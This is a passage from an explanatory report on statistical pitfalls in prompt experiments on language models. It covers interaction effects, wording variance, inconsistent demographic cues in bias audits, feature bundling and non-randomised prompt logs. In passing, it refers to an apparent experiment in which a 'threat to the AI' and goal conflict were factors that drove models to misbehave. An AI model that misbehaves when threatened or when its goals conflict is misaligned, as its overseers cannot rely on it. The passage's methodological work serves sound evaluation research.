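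73.8 + 5.5 + 8.5 − 2.4 = 85.4

but the actual score was 73.2, so the interaction was −12.2 points. Adding the effects on the logarithmic scale of the odds would have predicted about 85%, so the choice of scale does not explain the gap. The average interaction over the eight combinations with all three constraints was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but slightly positive for the two GPT-4.1 models.

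The evidence for the size of these interactions is weaker than it appears from the totals. The formula adds three scores and subtracts the unconstrained score twice, so if that score happened to be 3 points too low, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. In a direct comparison, adding the persona and the urgency to a request for JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 79.3% to 73.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

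Interactions also make the average effect of a randomised factor depend on the rest of the design. Survey researchers who randomise several features of an imaginary candidate or product call this the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of those others. A factor can therefore have different causal effects for different sets of prompts, each of them correct. In the programming experiment, extreme urgency raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 9.1 points when the prompt had no other constraint, but by 3.6 points on average over all formats and personas.

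A variance share can contain an interaction without the reader noticing. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to test questions, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, and checked that almost all of them left the meaning intact. They then divided the variance in whether a model's answers were correct:

Var(Y) = Var(average for each question) + average of (variance within each question)

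The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second measures how much the result for one question changes with its wording, and it accounted for up to half of the variance for some models. But this term also includes every interaction between question and wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly only with wording A, and another only with wording B. Neither wording is better on average, yet the method attributes all of the variance to wording. The researchers also ran each version only once, so the term includes chance differences between runs. They therefore describe it as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

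### Different wordings of the same factor

A tester who randomises a "threat to the AI" is randomising texts meant to convey a threat, and another text with the same purpose may have a different effect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts that asked three language models for medical, salary or legal advice. The right advice did not depend on the user's race or gender. The prompts signalled these through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Some also signalled race through translation into African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans.

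For each prompt, they measured how far each kind of cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. Interchangeable cues for the same group would move the answers in much the same way. Lists of names from different sources had nearly the same effects, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation between names and explicit statements was about 0.84, but for Black users, dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the other cues. Across both races, changing the kind of cue made more difference than changing the group. The correlation was about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, and 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group.

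The choice of cue can reverse the conclusion of an audit. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with at least one cue and less favourable answers with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Gender cues conflicted in the same way in eight of the nine combinations. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the difference in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

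Part of the explanation is that each cue changes more than the user's apparent identity. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and introduces new topics, and dialect changes the grammar of the request. The kind of cue explained 45% of the variance in the prompts' reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. When the researchers asked the model OLMo 2 to guess the user's race, it never guessed that the writer of a dialect prompt was Black. Yet dialect produced larger racial differences in OLMo 2's answers than in either other model's. OLMo 2 must have responded to something in the language without making the inference the researchers had intended to trigger.

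*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) calls this problem "feature bundling bias". Random assignment guarantees that the inserted text caused the difference in behaviour but does not identify which property of the text was responsible. A factor's share of the variance is therefore specific to the wording used. In the institute's experiment, goal conflict may have had a larger effect than the effectiveness of misbehaving partly because its text was longer and more explicit.

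A tester can reduce the problem by writing several versions of each factor and choosing among them at random. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result separately, along with the range, because a single average would hide the differences between them.

### Prompts that nobody randomised

Companies have large logs of prompts that people wrote for their own purposes, and comparing these prompts is cheaper than running an experiment. But users may write more elaborate prompts for harder questions, so elaborate prompts can appear to lower performance. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with double machine learning. Using only the question, one statistical model predicts the score and another predicts the prompt's features. The analyst subtracts these predictions from the actual values, then relates what is left of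 the score to what is left of the prompt's features. The result is causal only if the measured features of the question capture everything that influenced both the choice of prompt and the score.

Chen and colleagues tested their method by running every prompt on every question, for instance 201 prompts on 185 mathematics problems, so the difficulty of a question could not influence the choice of prompt. The method found better prompts than several alternatives did, but it was not tested on ordinary logs, so these experiments do not show that it can remove the bias from them.

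In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied prompts that had not been randomised but came from programs that repeatedly edit a prompt to improve a model's performance. Their main analysis compared 2,095 pairs of prompts before and after an edit, giving more weight to edits that were unusual for the kind of prompt being edited. Of 60 associations between a type of edit and a type of task, 11 were significant before correcting for the number of tests and only two were significant afterwards. Both concerned tasks with a sequence of steps, where accuracy rose by about 6 points more after edits that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning, and about 6 points less after edits that added irrelevant material.

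Gong and Wen decline to call even these two results causal. The programs often changed several features in one edit, and after earlier prompts had failed, they tended to add instructions about how to approach the task. The weights could adjust for the length of the previous prompt and other recorded details, but not for the full history of failures that led to the edit.
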